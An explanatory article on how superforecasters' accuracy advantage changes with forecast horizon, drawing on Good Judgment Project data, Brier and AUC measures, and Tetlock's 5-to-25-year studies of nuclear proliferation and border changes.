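# How superforecasters' accuracy advantage changes with forecast horizon, and whether long-range forecasting works

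## How forecasting accuracy is measured at different distances from the outcome

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of putting accurate probabilities on world events. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a research team that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournament, which the GJP won. Most of the questions resolved within a year, so the tournament offers little direct evidence on whether superforecasters keep their advantage when forecasting five, ten or twenty-five years ahead. Using the tournament to study shorter horizons requires accuracy measures that fairly compare a forecast made a week before an event with one made a year before.

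### The Good Judgment Project

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which five research programs used their own methods to collect and combine forecasts on questions that the intelligence community had selected. The tournament drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions (Schoemaker and Tetlock, *Superforecasting*, 2016). A typical question named an event and a deadline. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. Another asked whether the six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 May 2014 (Mellers, *Returns to Precision*).

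*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the design. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. They answered each question with a probability from 0% to 100% and could change it as often as they liked until the question closed. The GJP paid them a flat fee ($150 in the first year, $250 in the second) regardless of accuracy. It also randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and to work alone or with others.

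After each year, the GJP gave the title "superforecaster" to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters. The first group had 60 members, five from each experimental condition, and the GJP put them into five teams of twelve for the following year. Mellers and colleagues found that the group's accuracy did not regress to the mean in that second year, even though anyone who ranks at the top after one year has probably had some luck. Individuals did move in and out of the group. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, puts the share who kept their status from one year to the next at roughly 70%.

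The superforecasters' later scores reflect teamwork and effort as well as talent. They worked with each other, and in the second year they made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.4 for people working alone and 1.6 for regular teams. This affects any breakdown of accuracy by date, because a forecast counted towards a person's score every day until that person changed it. On a given day, a superforecaster's forecast was therefore likely to be more recent than anyone else's. When Mellers and colleagues compared early and late forecasts, they dealt with this by sorting forecasts by when people made them.

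### Forecast horizon and question length

The forecast horizon is the time from when a forecast is made to when its question resolves. Question length is the time from when the question opens to when it resolves. One GJP question, which opened on 1 September 2011, asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by 31 December. It resolved on 11 December, when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so its length was 101 days. A forecast made on 1 September had a horizon of 101 days and one made on 1 December had a horizon of ten, although nobody forecasting on 1 December could have known that only ten days remained.

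A question can test forecasts only at horizons up to the length of time it stays open. In the first two years of the tournament, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, ranging from 2 to 418. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 GJP forecasts on 380 questions from all four years. The forecasts came an average of 76 days before the question closed, with a standard deviation of 80 days. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts most GJP horizons at one to six months.

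### The Brier score and calibration

IARPA scored the teams with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Two versions of the score are in use, and one gives values twice as large as the other.

Mellers and colleagues add up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, which gives a scale from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, a 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not. Friedman and colleagues divide by the number of answers, which gives a scale from 0 to 1, so the same forecast scores 0.01 or 0.81. Always answering 50% scores 0.5 on the first scale and 0.25 on the second. The average of 0.153 that Friedman and colleagues report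 for all forecasters would therefore be 0.306 on the Mellers scale.

The square has a purpose. Suppose that the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster reports q. On the 0-to-1 scale the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² is zero when the forecaster reports the true chance, so honest forecasts get the best expected score. The term p(1 − p) remains no matter how good the forecaster is. Someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time still averages 0.16. On the wider scale that is 0.32, a score Kokotajlo places around the middle of the GJP's field.

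Over many forecasts the average score splits up in a similar way:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. The calibration term is the average squared difference between the two, so zero is perfect. Resolution measures how well a forecaster tells cases apart, and it is large when events given high probabilities happen much more often than events given low ones. Variability equals b(1 − b) on the 0-to-1 scale, where b is the base rate, or how often events of this kind happen, so forecasters can't affect it. Mellers and colleagues give the example of rain, which is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more.

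### AUC

Some studies of forecast horizons use a different statistic, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To follow accuracy over time, researchers compute AUC separately for forecasts made 10 days before resolution, 100 days before, and so on.

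AUC depends only on how forecasts are ranked, so it does not measure calibration. For example, if a forecaster gave 80% and 40% to two events that happened, and 50% and 10% to two that did not, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order (only 40% against 50% is wrong), so the AUC is 0.75. The Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.165. If every forecast is divided by ten, to 8%, 4%, 5% and 1%, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the Brier score rises to 0.443 because the forecasts are far too low for events that happen half the time.

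Tetlock and colleagues cite a rival research program's argument that AUC is the better metric because it makes "only ordinal assumptions about probability scales". AUC measures how well forecasts rank events by likelihood without testing whether the probabilities themselves are accurate, so it is less useful to a decision-maker who needs to know whether a risk is 4% or 40%.

Muehlhauser's rough description of AUC, as how often forecasters were on "the right side of maybe" (above 50% on the correct answer), can mislead. A forecaster who gives 30% to the one coup that happens and 2% to every coup that does not has a perfect AUC of 1, despite being on the wrong side of maybe about the coup that happened. Conversely, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting* pointed out that someone can answer 50% to most questions and 90% to one, be well calibrated, and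 still have an AUC of about 0.52. A low AUC at a long horizon is therefore a sign that forecasters could not tell the cases apart, but they may have known this and given probabilities that reflected it.

### Hard questions and poor forecasters

If a group's Brier score worsens from 0.10 a month ahead to 0.20 a year ahead, its members may reason badly about distant events, or the distant questions may have been harder. The raw scores aren't enough to tell which. Muehlhauser notes that people who forecast sports or weather may have better Brier scores than people who forecast new social movements simply because their subject is easier. Some long-range questions are easy too. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues observe in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that nobody needed to be a genius to rate Pakistan a greater proliferation risk than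 Iceland.

Questions of the form "will this happen by that date?" get easier as the deadline approaches, even if nobody learns anything about the future. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread illustrated this with earthquakes. If the chance of an earthquake is a constant 0.1% per day, the chance of at least one in 365 days is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. If none has struck by the time 30 days remain, the chance is about 3%. A forecaster who knows only the daily rate has an expected Brier score of 0.21 at the start and 0.03 with 30 days left, a sevenfold improvement due entirely to the shorter time remaining.

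The usual remedy is a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score).

The reference is a simple method scored on the same questions, usually one that always forecasts the base rate. A skill of 0.25 means the forecaster's error was a quarter lower than the reference's, zero means no improvement, and a negative number means the simple method did better. Skill doesn't depend on which Brier scale is used. On events with a 50% base rate, the reference scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores 0.20 has a skill of 0.20. On events with a 5% base rate, the reference scores 0.0475, so a forecaster who scores 0.04 has a skill of only 0.16, even though their raw error is one-fifth as large. In the decomposition above, skill against the base rate is resolution minus calibration error, divided by variability.

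The base rate used as a reference for measuring skill has to cover the same period as the forecast. The earthquake forecaster correctly shows zero skill throughout when the reference is the base rate for the days remaining, but appears to have a skill of about 0.73 in the last month if the reference stays at the original 31%.

Good benchmarks for judging forecasts can be hard to find in world politics. The South China Sea question had a base rate, because clashes of the kind it asked about occurred in roughly 20% of four-month periods. Where no base rate exists, Muehlhauser suggests polling educated people or extending the trend in a straight line. Tetlock could also calculate what random guessing would have scored in his earlier study of experts, *Expert Political Judgment*.

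Even with a good reference, one question shows very little about forecasting skill. The GJP's best forecasters started near 20% on the South China Sea question and sensibly lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident, but then the stabbing resolved the question as yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the 0-to-2 scale, worse than both the 1.31 of untrained people working alone and the 1.28 that a constant forecast of 20% would have scored.

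### Two ways to state an advantage

When two groups answer the same questions on the same days, question difficulty affects both, so their scores can be compared without an outside benchmark. GJP volunteers chose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues standardised scores within each question before comparing groups. The superforecasters' advantage can be measured as the gap in score at a given horizon, or as a lead time, which is how many days earlier they reach a given level of accuracy than regular forecasters do. Tetlock uses lead time in *How much better can we get*, where he says that superforecaster teams were as accurate 400 days before the outcome as regular forecasters were 150 days before it, a lead of 250 days.

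The invented scores below, on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, show how much these claims can differ, though people tend to treat them as the same.

| Horizon | Regular forecasters | Superforecasters | Gap in score | Horizon at which regular forecasters match the superforecasters | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 15 days | 15 days |
| 60 days | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 30 days | 30 days |
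| 120 days | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 60 days | 60 days |
| 240 days | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 120 days | 120 days |

Between 30 and 240 days from the outcome, the accuracy gap shrinks by more than two-thirds while the lead time grows eightfold. Someone could therefore use this table to argue either that the advantage fades with distance or that it grows, depending on the measure. The measures differ because accuracy changes slowly from month to month when the outcome is far away, so a small difference in accuracy corresponds to many days of lead time.

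For the same reason, lead times at long horizons are also sensitive to small errors in the scores. If the superforecasters' true score at 240 days were 0.21 instead of 0.20, their lead would fall from 120 days to about 60, whereas an error of the same size at 30 days would change it by only two days. A lead time also applies only to the kind of question it was measured on. Kokotajlo gives the example that information about the weather goes out of date in days, while information about the climate stays useful for decades.

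## What the data show within a year of resolution

The most direct evidence on how the superforecasters' advantage changes with forecast horizon is a graph in *Exploring the Optimal Forecasting Frontier*, the GJP's unpublished report to IARPA on the tournament's fourth year. Muehlhauser reproduces the graph in a footnote. It plots AUC against days left before questions closed, with one curve for superforecasters and one for regular forecasters. It covers yes-or-no questions from the second, third and fourth years, except conditional questions (those asking whether one thing will happen if another does).

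About 375 days before questions closed, regular forecasters scored near 0.5, the score expected from guessing, while superforecasters scored well above it. Superforecasters did about as well at 375 days as at 125 days. Just before closing, both groups scored close to a perfect 1. On this measure, the superforecasters' advantage is largest a year out and almost disappears by closing.

Muehlhauser describes AUC as "the right side of maybe", which is looser than the measure itself, so regular forecasters may still have been on the correct side of 50% most of the time at 375 days. He says nobody can know how quickly the superforecasters' accuracy would have declined on questions with much longer horizons, but that the graph is at least compatible with "fairly slowly".

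### Claims about lead time

Tetlock has also described this advantage as a lead time, but his figures vary. According to *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, as quoted by Kokotajlo, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate across all four years than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. In *How much better can we get*, Tetlock compares superforecaster teams at 400 days with regular forecasters at 150. In *A Short Course in Superforecasting*, a master class for the website Edge, Tetlock (2015) cited curves by the researcher Mark Steyvers and said that superforecasters did about as well 400 days out as regular people did about 80 days out. Kokotajlo, who also quotes this remark, found the accompanying graph hard to interpret.

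These claims put superforecasters' lead at more than 200 days, 250 days and about 320 days. They may be compatible, because the book gives only a minimum, the 250-day figure is for teams, and Steyvers's curves measure how well forecasters separate events that happen from events that don't. But regular forecasters can't have matched the same superforecasters on the same measure at both 80 and 150 days unless their accuracy barely changed in between.

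The flat part of the AUC graph helps explain why the leads are so long. If superforecasters were equally accurate at 125 and 375 days, then regular forecasters at 80 days matched both results. The lead is 45 days when measured from the 125-day result and 295 days when measured from the 375-day result, so a lead of most of a year depends on choosing the far end of the curve.

### Good Judgment Inc.'s comparison

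After the tournament, many superforecasters forecast for Good Judgment Inc., the GJP's commercial successor. In *Superforecasters*, Karvetski (2021) compared their accuracy with that of users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website that anyone can join. The paper is the company's own, and a large advantage for superforecasters would help the company sell its services. Good Judgment's *Want better forecasting?* promotes a monitoring tool, custom forecasts and training.

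The comparison covers 219 superforecasters and 14,179 public users on 108 questions that appeared on both platforms over six years and stayed open for an average of 214 days. To stop either group from benefiting from later news, Karvetski used only days on which at least one member of each group had forecast the same question. He averaged each group's scores for the day, then averaged across all 16,358 question-days. Superforecasters scored 0.166 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale, 36% lower than the public users' 0.259. When he combined each group's forecasts into a single daily forecast, superforecasters scored 0.146, 25% lower than the public users' 0.195. Combining forecasts lets individual errors cancel out, which removes much of the public users' disadvantage.

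Karvetski also broke the scores down by days to resolution. Superforecasters were more accurate at every horizon, and he describes the gains as relatively consistent across timelines. Superforecasters 30 days before resolution were about as accurate as public users just before it. Public users 30 days out were less accurate than superforecasters at any point up to 300 days out.

Unlike the gap in the GJP's AUC graph, this one remains at resolution. One likely reason is that AUC ignores calibration. A forecaster who, just before questions close, gives 80% to every event that will happen and 20% to every event that won't has a perfect AUC but scores 0.08 on Karvetski's scale. Karvetski's public users were less well calibrated than superforecasters, with probabilities that missed the actual frequencies by an average of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4. When the public users gave probabilities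 close to zero (0.4% on average), the events happened 6.5% of the time.

The comparison groups also differ, because the GJP's regular forecasters had committed to a long study, whereas Karvetski's average public user forecast fewer than three of his 108 questions. The average superforecaster forecast 25. Public users also made fewer forecasts per question (2.8, compared with 11 for superforecasters), although matching forecasts by day prevents old ones from counting against them. Karvetski's results are good evidence that practised, selected forecasters beat casual ones at every horizon up to 300 days. They are weaker evidence of how far superforecasters would beat other committed forecasters.

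### The shrinking window

Some of the improvement near a deadline requires no foresight, as in the earthquake example. Suppose an event has a constant 2% chance of happening each month, and the question is whether it will happen within 12 months. A forecaster who knows this risk initially forecasts 21.5% and, if the event hasn't happened with one month left, forecasts 2%. The expected Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale falls from 0.169 to 0.020.

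Superforecasters and regular forecasters answer the same questions, so the shrinking window can't create an accuracy gap between two groups with the same knowledge, though it can change the size of an existing one. In the table below, a second forecaster wrongly believes the monthly risk is 4%.

| Months left, if nothing has happened | Correct forecast | Expected Brier score | Forecast assuming 4% a month | Expected Brier score | Gap |
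|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21.5% | 0.169 | 38.7% | 0.199 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 11.4% | 0.101 | 21.7% | 0.112 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.020 | 4.0% | 0.020 | less than 0.001 |

The second forecaster makes the same mistake all year, but it adds less to their Brier score as the time left for the event to happen runs out. Regular forecasters' scores may therefore approach the superforecasters' near a deadline even if they still understand the question less well. For the same reason, a larger gap at long horizons doesn't prove that superforecasters' judgement is especially good there.

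This mistake does not affect AUC, because doubling the risk on questions with equal time left keeps them in the same order. But the shrinking window can distort AUC in another way if researchers count days back from when each question resolved. For example, suppose they score a large set of these 12-month questions on the forecasts made one month before resolution. If the event never happened, the question ran for the full year, so one month remained and the correct forecast was 2%. If the event happened in the fifth month, eight months remained when the forecast was made, so the correct forecast was about 15%. Almost all the questions where the event happened therefore have higher forecasts than those where it didn't, even though the forecaster had no warning of any event. The AUC is about 0.96, compared with 0.5 for forecasts made 12 months before resolution.

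The regular forecasters' curve in the GJP graph has a similar shape, rising from chance a year out to near-perfect accuracy at closing. Part of that rise may reflect the way questions close, though the effect is probably weaker in the tournament than in this example because real questions vary in length and often come with warning signs. The superforecasters' good result at 375 days is harder to explain this way, since the effect disappears at the longest horizon a question allows and would help both groups equally.

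### Which questions supply the far end

Few GJP questions stayed open long enough to test forecasts made 375 days before resolution, which is nearly four standard deviations above the tournament's average horizon. The left and right ends of the AUC graph are therefore based on different sets of questions.

AUC is unreliable at the longest horizons because few questions are open that far from resolution. If ten questions are open and two of the events eventually happen, a forecaster's AUC depends on only 16 pairs, each matching an event that happened with one that didn't. Each pair ranked in the wrong order lowers the AUC by about 0.06. Adding thousands of forecasters doesn't solve this, because they are all forecasting the same ten outcomes, and one surprising event can lower nearly everyone's AUC at once.

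The long questions may also be easier or harder than the rest, and data from two forecasting websites used mostly by hobbyists show how much this can matter. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav analysed about 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook and 48,000 data points from Metaculus, with horizons from a day to ten years. The Metaculus data are snapshots of the community's combined forecast, so they cannot be used to compare individuals. Neither site's data distinguish superforecasters from other users.

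With all forecasts pooled, time to resolution had almost no relationship with accuracy. More distant forecasts were very slightly worse on Metaculus (a correlation of 0.02 between time to resolution and Brier score) and very slightly better on PredictionBook (−0.02). When niplav compared whole questions, longer ones had slightly better scores on PredictionBook (−0.05) and showed no reliable difference on Metaculus (−0.01). The expected pattern, with later forecasts generally more accurate than earlier ones, appeared on both sites only when niplav compared forecasts on the same question.

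These results are compatible if people tend to ask easier questions about the more distant future. For example, suppose forecasters on an easy, long-running question score 0.10 at 300 days and 0.02 at 30 days, while forecasters on a hard, short-running question score 0.25 at 30 days and 0.20 at five. Accuracy improves over time on both questions. But the average score is 0.135 at 30 days and 0.10 at 300, so the averages alone would suggest that people forecast better further in advance.

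The same mixing could produce the flat part of the superforecasters' AUC curve. Their accuracy on any given question might be lower at 375 days from closing than at 125, but the curve could still be flat if the questions that remain at 375 days are easier to tell apart. The slope of the curve is therefore poor evidence of how quickly foresight fades, and Muehlhauser relies on that slope when he says it fades "fairly slowly".

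This objection applies less to the gap between the groups. If the long questions had been easy for everyone, regular forecasters would also have done well on them, but they scored near chance. These few questions may still have happened to suit the superforecasters, or the superforecasters may have chosen more carefully which ones to answer. A better test would use only questions that stayed open for more than a year, have both groups forecast every one at fixed intervals, and track the gap from opening to deadline.

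### Why superforecasters do better

In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used GJP data to divide the superforecasters' advantage into three parts. In their example, someone flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Without any clues, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. A forecaster who learns the first flip says 0% or 50%, depending on the result, and this variation is useful because it reflects information about the outcome. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated flip for the first one also says 0% or 50%, but that variation is noise.

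The true probabilities of world events are unknown, so Satopää and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate bias, information and noise. In the model, an event happens if the sum of many signals is above zero. Each forecaster sees some of the signals and may misread them. Bias is the average amount by which a group's readings are too high or too low. Information measures how closely the readings follow the true sum, from 0 for no information to 1 for perfect knowledge. Noise is variation in the readings that is unrelated to the outcome.

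Satopää and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and rephrased them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Such changes happened about 19% of the time. Their main results are for forecasts 30 days before resolution. The last column of the table gives each group's Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Group, 30 days out | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
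|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| Trained regular teams | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Superforecaster teams | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The regular groups gave too much probability to change, while the superforecasters had little bias in either direction. Satopää and colleagues calculated how the expected Brier score would change if a regular group acquired the superforecasters' bias, information and noise. Because the effects depend on the order in which the three change, they averaged over all six orders. For trained teams, lower noise would reduce the expected score by 16.9%, lower bias by 10.0% and better information by 6.4%. For untrained individuals, the reductions would be 23.5%, 15.0% and 8.1%. In both cases, lower noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage and better information for less than a fifth.

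This was a surprise because earlier GJP papers had emphasised superforecasters' skill at spotting subtle clues. Karvetski later found a similar pattern in Good Judgment Inc.'s data. When at least two people from each group forecast the same question on the same day, the standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points among superforecasters and 10.2 among public users. That spread is only a rough measure of noise, because people can have good reasons to disagree, and reading colleagues' forecasts can lead people to agree when they shouldn't.

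The GJP analysis may exaggerate the role of skill. Satopää and colleagues carried each forecast forward until the person changed it, and superforecasters updated far more often. Some of what appears in the model as regular forecasters' noise or lack of information may therefore come from neglecting to update their forecasts.

Satopää and colleagues also repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before resolution. At 60 days, superforecasters had less noise and less bias than trained teams, and modestly more information. All three differences were smaller on the last day, but information became a larger part of the advantage as resolution approached and more news came in.

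The superforecasters' advantage in bias disappeared and became a small disadvantage about ten days before resolution. By then their average forecast had fallen below the actual rate of change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some reported 0% when there was still time for a surprise because they were trying to come first, though they can't be sure of the motive. Cutting a forecast from 5% to 0.5% improves the score slightly if the event doesn't happen but risks a large penalty if it does. Five days before resolution, superforecasters gave some events an average probability of less than 5%, and about 1% of those events happened. None of the events to which trained teams gave less than 5% happened.

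The results at 60 days suggest that the superforecasters' advantage at longer horizons comes mainly from steady, well-centred probabilities, though the analysis stops well short of the 375 days in the AUC graph. Such an advantage could persist even when nobody has useful news and superforecasters can't tell which events will happen. If 20% of a set of events will happen, a forecaster who always says 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while one who switches at random between 5% and 35% scores about 0.18. The superforecasters' AUC a year out, however, suggests that they could still tell which events were more likely, at least on the few questions that lasted long enough to test it.

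## Tetlock's claim that foresight fades, and the evidence from 5 to 25 years

Few GJP questions ran for more than a year, and Tetlock has doubted that anyone can forecast much further ahead. In a passage of *Superforecasting* that Muehlhauser quotes, he and Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from occasional lucky hits. They added that in Tetlock's earlier research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out".

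Their reasoning comes from the study of nonlinear systems, in which a small cause can have a disproportionately large effect. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that shortening one input to a computer simulation of the weather from 0.506127 to 0.506 could produce a very different long-term forecast. In politics, the protests that grew into the Arab Spring began after a Tunisian, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire in December 2010 following a police shakedown. Nobody can measure the present precisely enough to catch every such detail, so forecasts should become less informative as the horizon lengthens.

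Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, compared the fading of foresight to shuffling a pack of cards, where about seven shuffles remove all trace of the original order. He said that anyone forecasting five years ahead would find it very hard to do appreciably better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, and that those who do still don't beat simple extrapolation.

But even if events are sensitive to small causes, some are more predictable than others, because some forces push events back towards their earlier course. For example, sanctions or alliances can lead a government to give up a weapons programme. Researchers therefore need to measure how quickly foresight fades for each topic.

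### What Tetlock's study of experts found

The claim about five years is based on *Expert Political Judgment* (EPJ), a study Tetlock began in the 1980s and published as a book in 2005. Experts gave probabilities on questions such as whether the largest party in a legislature would still be the largest after the next election or the next two, and whether economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over two or five years. Each expert covered two countries inside their field and two outside it, so the same people made both the expert and the non-expert forecasts.

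In the published results, "short-term" means one or two years and "long-term" usually means three to five. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, and no 25-year ones. Muehlhauser gives these scores from the book:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 0.023 |
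| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 0.021 |

The square root of the calibration error gives the typical gap between the forecast probabilities and the actual frequencies. For experts, this gap grew from about 15 percentage points in the short term to about 16 in the long term. Tetlock's rule of thumb is that a discrimination (or resolution) score of 0.01 means the forecasts captured about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Experts' forecasts therefore captured about 16% in the short term and 13% in the long term.

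Accuracy moved towards chance, but not far, and Muehlhauser remarks that the decline was smaller than he had assumed when he first heard the claim. The experts had little accuracy to lose. If variability was about 0.17, as Tetlock's rule of thumb implies, their skill against the base rate was roughly 0.02 in the short term and −0.03 in the long term. But their lead over non-experts disappeared. Both groups had the same long-term discrimination, and the non-experts were better calibrated.

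Tetlock was later less pessimistic. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a 2019 conversation with Nathan Labenz at an effective altruism conference, he said that people can predict some longer-term things when there is a very strong scientific basis for doing so. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues wrote that EPJ had not shown forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile, and that it "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy". This is compatible with the passage in *Superforecasting*, which reports a lack of evidence about ten-year forecasts, although it is easy to read that passage as proof that such forecasts fail.

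### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The 2023 paper, which appeared in a journal issue in 2024, provides some of the missing data. EPJ had included a few side exercises with horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 Tetlock and colleagues could score them on two topics: the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. They chose these topics because change in both is slow and has known causes, which they said gave forecasters a sporting chance.

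Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues classed four of the 1988 participants as experts on nuclear proliferation. Of the 1997 participants, they classed eleven as experts on proliferation and nine as experts on borders, counting only people who had written articles or other analysis on the topic. The rest were highly educated generalists.

The nuclear questions asked how likely each country was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out at least one verifiable test explosion. Each survey covered 21 candidates, including a single entry for all terrorist groups. India and Pakistan met the standard in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Only the 1997 group answered the border questions, which covered 40 possible secessions and boundary changes. Nine of these happened within 25 years.

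The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale. The last column is the experts' skill, the share of the base-rate forecast's error that they removed, calculated from the rounded scores.

| Topic and horizon | Share of events that happened | Base-rate forecast | Non-experts | Experts | Experts' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
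| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

At 25 years, nuclear experts' error was about half lower than the base-rate forecast's, and border experts' was about an eighth lower. Because the scores are rounded, the reduction could be roughly 48% to 57% for the nuclear experts and 11% to 17% for the border experts. The five-year nuclear figure means very little, because it depends on a single event (Pakistan's tests, as forecast in 1997) and the scores are so small that the rounding error is large by comparison.

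Tetlock and colleagues measured the gap between experts and non-experts with Cohen's d, here the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Experts had a clear lead on nuclear weapons (d = 0.40), but the gap on borders was indistinguishable from zero (d = 0.08).

Raw error rose with the forecast horizon on both topics, but part of the rise came from harder questions. More borders change in 25 years than in five, which moves the base rate closer to 50% and leaves more uncertainty about each outcome. If border forecasters' error had stayed a third below the error from always forecasting the base rate, it would still have risen from 0.06 to about 0.11. It rose to 0.15, so slightly more than half of the increase came from the higher base rate and the rest from weaker foresight.

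AUC, which doesn't depend directly on the base rate, supports the same conclusion. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report that nuclear experts' AUC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. The experts' lead therefore grew with the forecast horizon, the opposite of EPJ's main results. On borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75, still well above chance, with little difference between the groups.

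The reply also describes a decision-maker who acts whenever an expert gives a five-year probability of at least 30%. That rule would have caught 82% of "all 5-year proliferation events", with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. But only one such event occurred, in Pakistan, and eleven experts gave a probability for it. The 82% means that nine of the eleven put it at 30% or more.

The average of several people's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's at every horizon, with the largest benefit at 25 years. At that horizon, a simple average also did slightly better than a more elaborate method designed to combine different people's information. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that disagreement about events that far off may be largely noise. Lower noise was the largest part of the superforecasters' advantage a month before resolution, so a similar advantage could in principle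 persist at long range.

### Why expertise helped on only one topic

The nuclear experts were better at separating the countries that built weapons from those that only looked likely to. Over 25 years, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea average chances of 71% to 75% of building them, compared with 51% to 54% from generalists. They gave Iraq 37% and Taiwan 1%, compared with 49% and 7% from generalists. The experts made a large error on Iran, giving it a 52% chance although it did not build a weapon.

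Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, notes that forecasters classified about 90% or more of cases correctly on both topics, but always predicting no change would have been right about 92% of the time on nuclear weapons and 85% on borders. Forecasts that gave more than a 50% chance are more informative. On nuclear weapons, experts were wrong in 15 of 66 such forecasts, and non-experts in 37 of 83.

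Poast attributes the difference to technical knowledge, which he thinks matters less in border disputes. People who follow a weapons programme through the news tend to underestimate how hard a bomb is to build. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, another of the commentators, argues that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Tetlock and colleagues find this convincing. Nuclear programmes have fairly well-defined requirements, whereas borders change for many local reasons, and few people can be experts on all of Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus.

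A third commentator, Etel Solingen, suspects that the generalists reasoned from a simple theory that any threatened country with the means will eventually build a bomb. They gave higher chances than the experts to six of the eight non-nuclear countries that fit this theory. But they gave lower chances to the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, even though all three faced serious threats. People who knew less, and so kept their forecasts closer to the middle, would have produced the same pattern.

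One expert with relevant knowledge wrote in 1997 notes that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, that India and Pakistan were close to declaring they had nuclear weapons, and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

### How risk adds up over time

Long-range forecasts also test whether people understand how risk accumulates. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

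1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

If an event has probability f in each period, the chance that it never happens in T periods is (1 − f)ᵀ, so the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. At 1% a year, the risk over a century is 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%.

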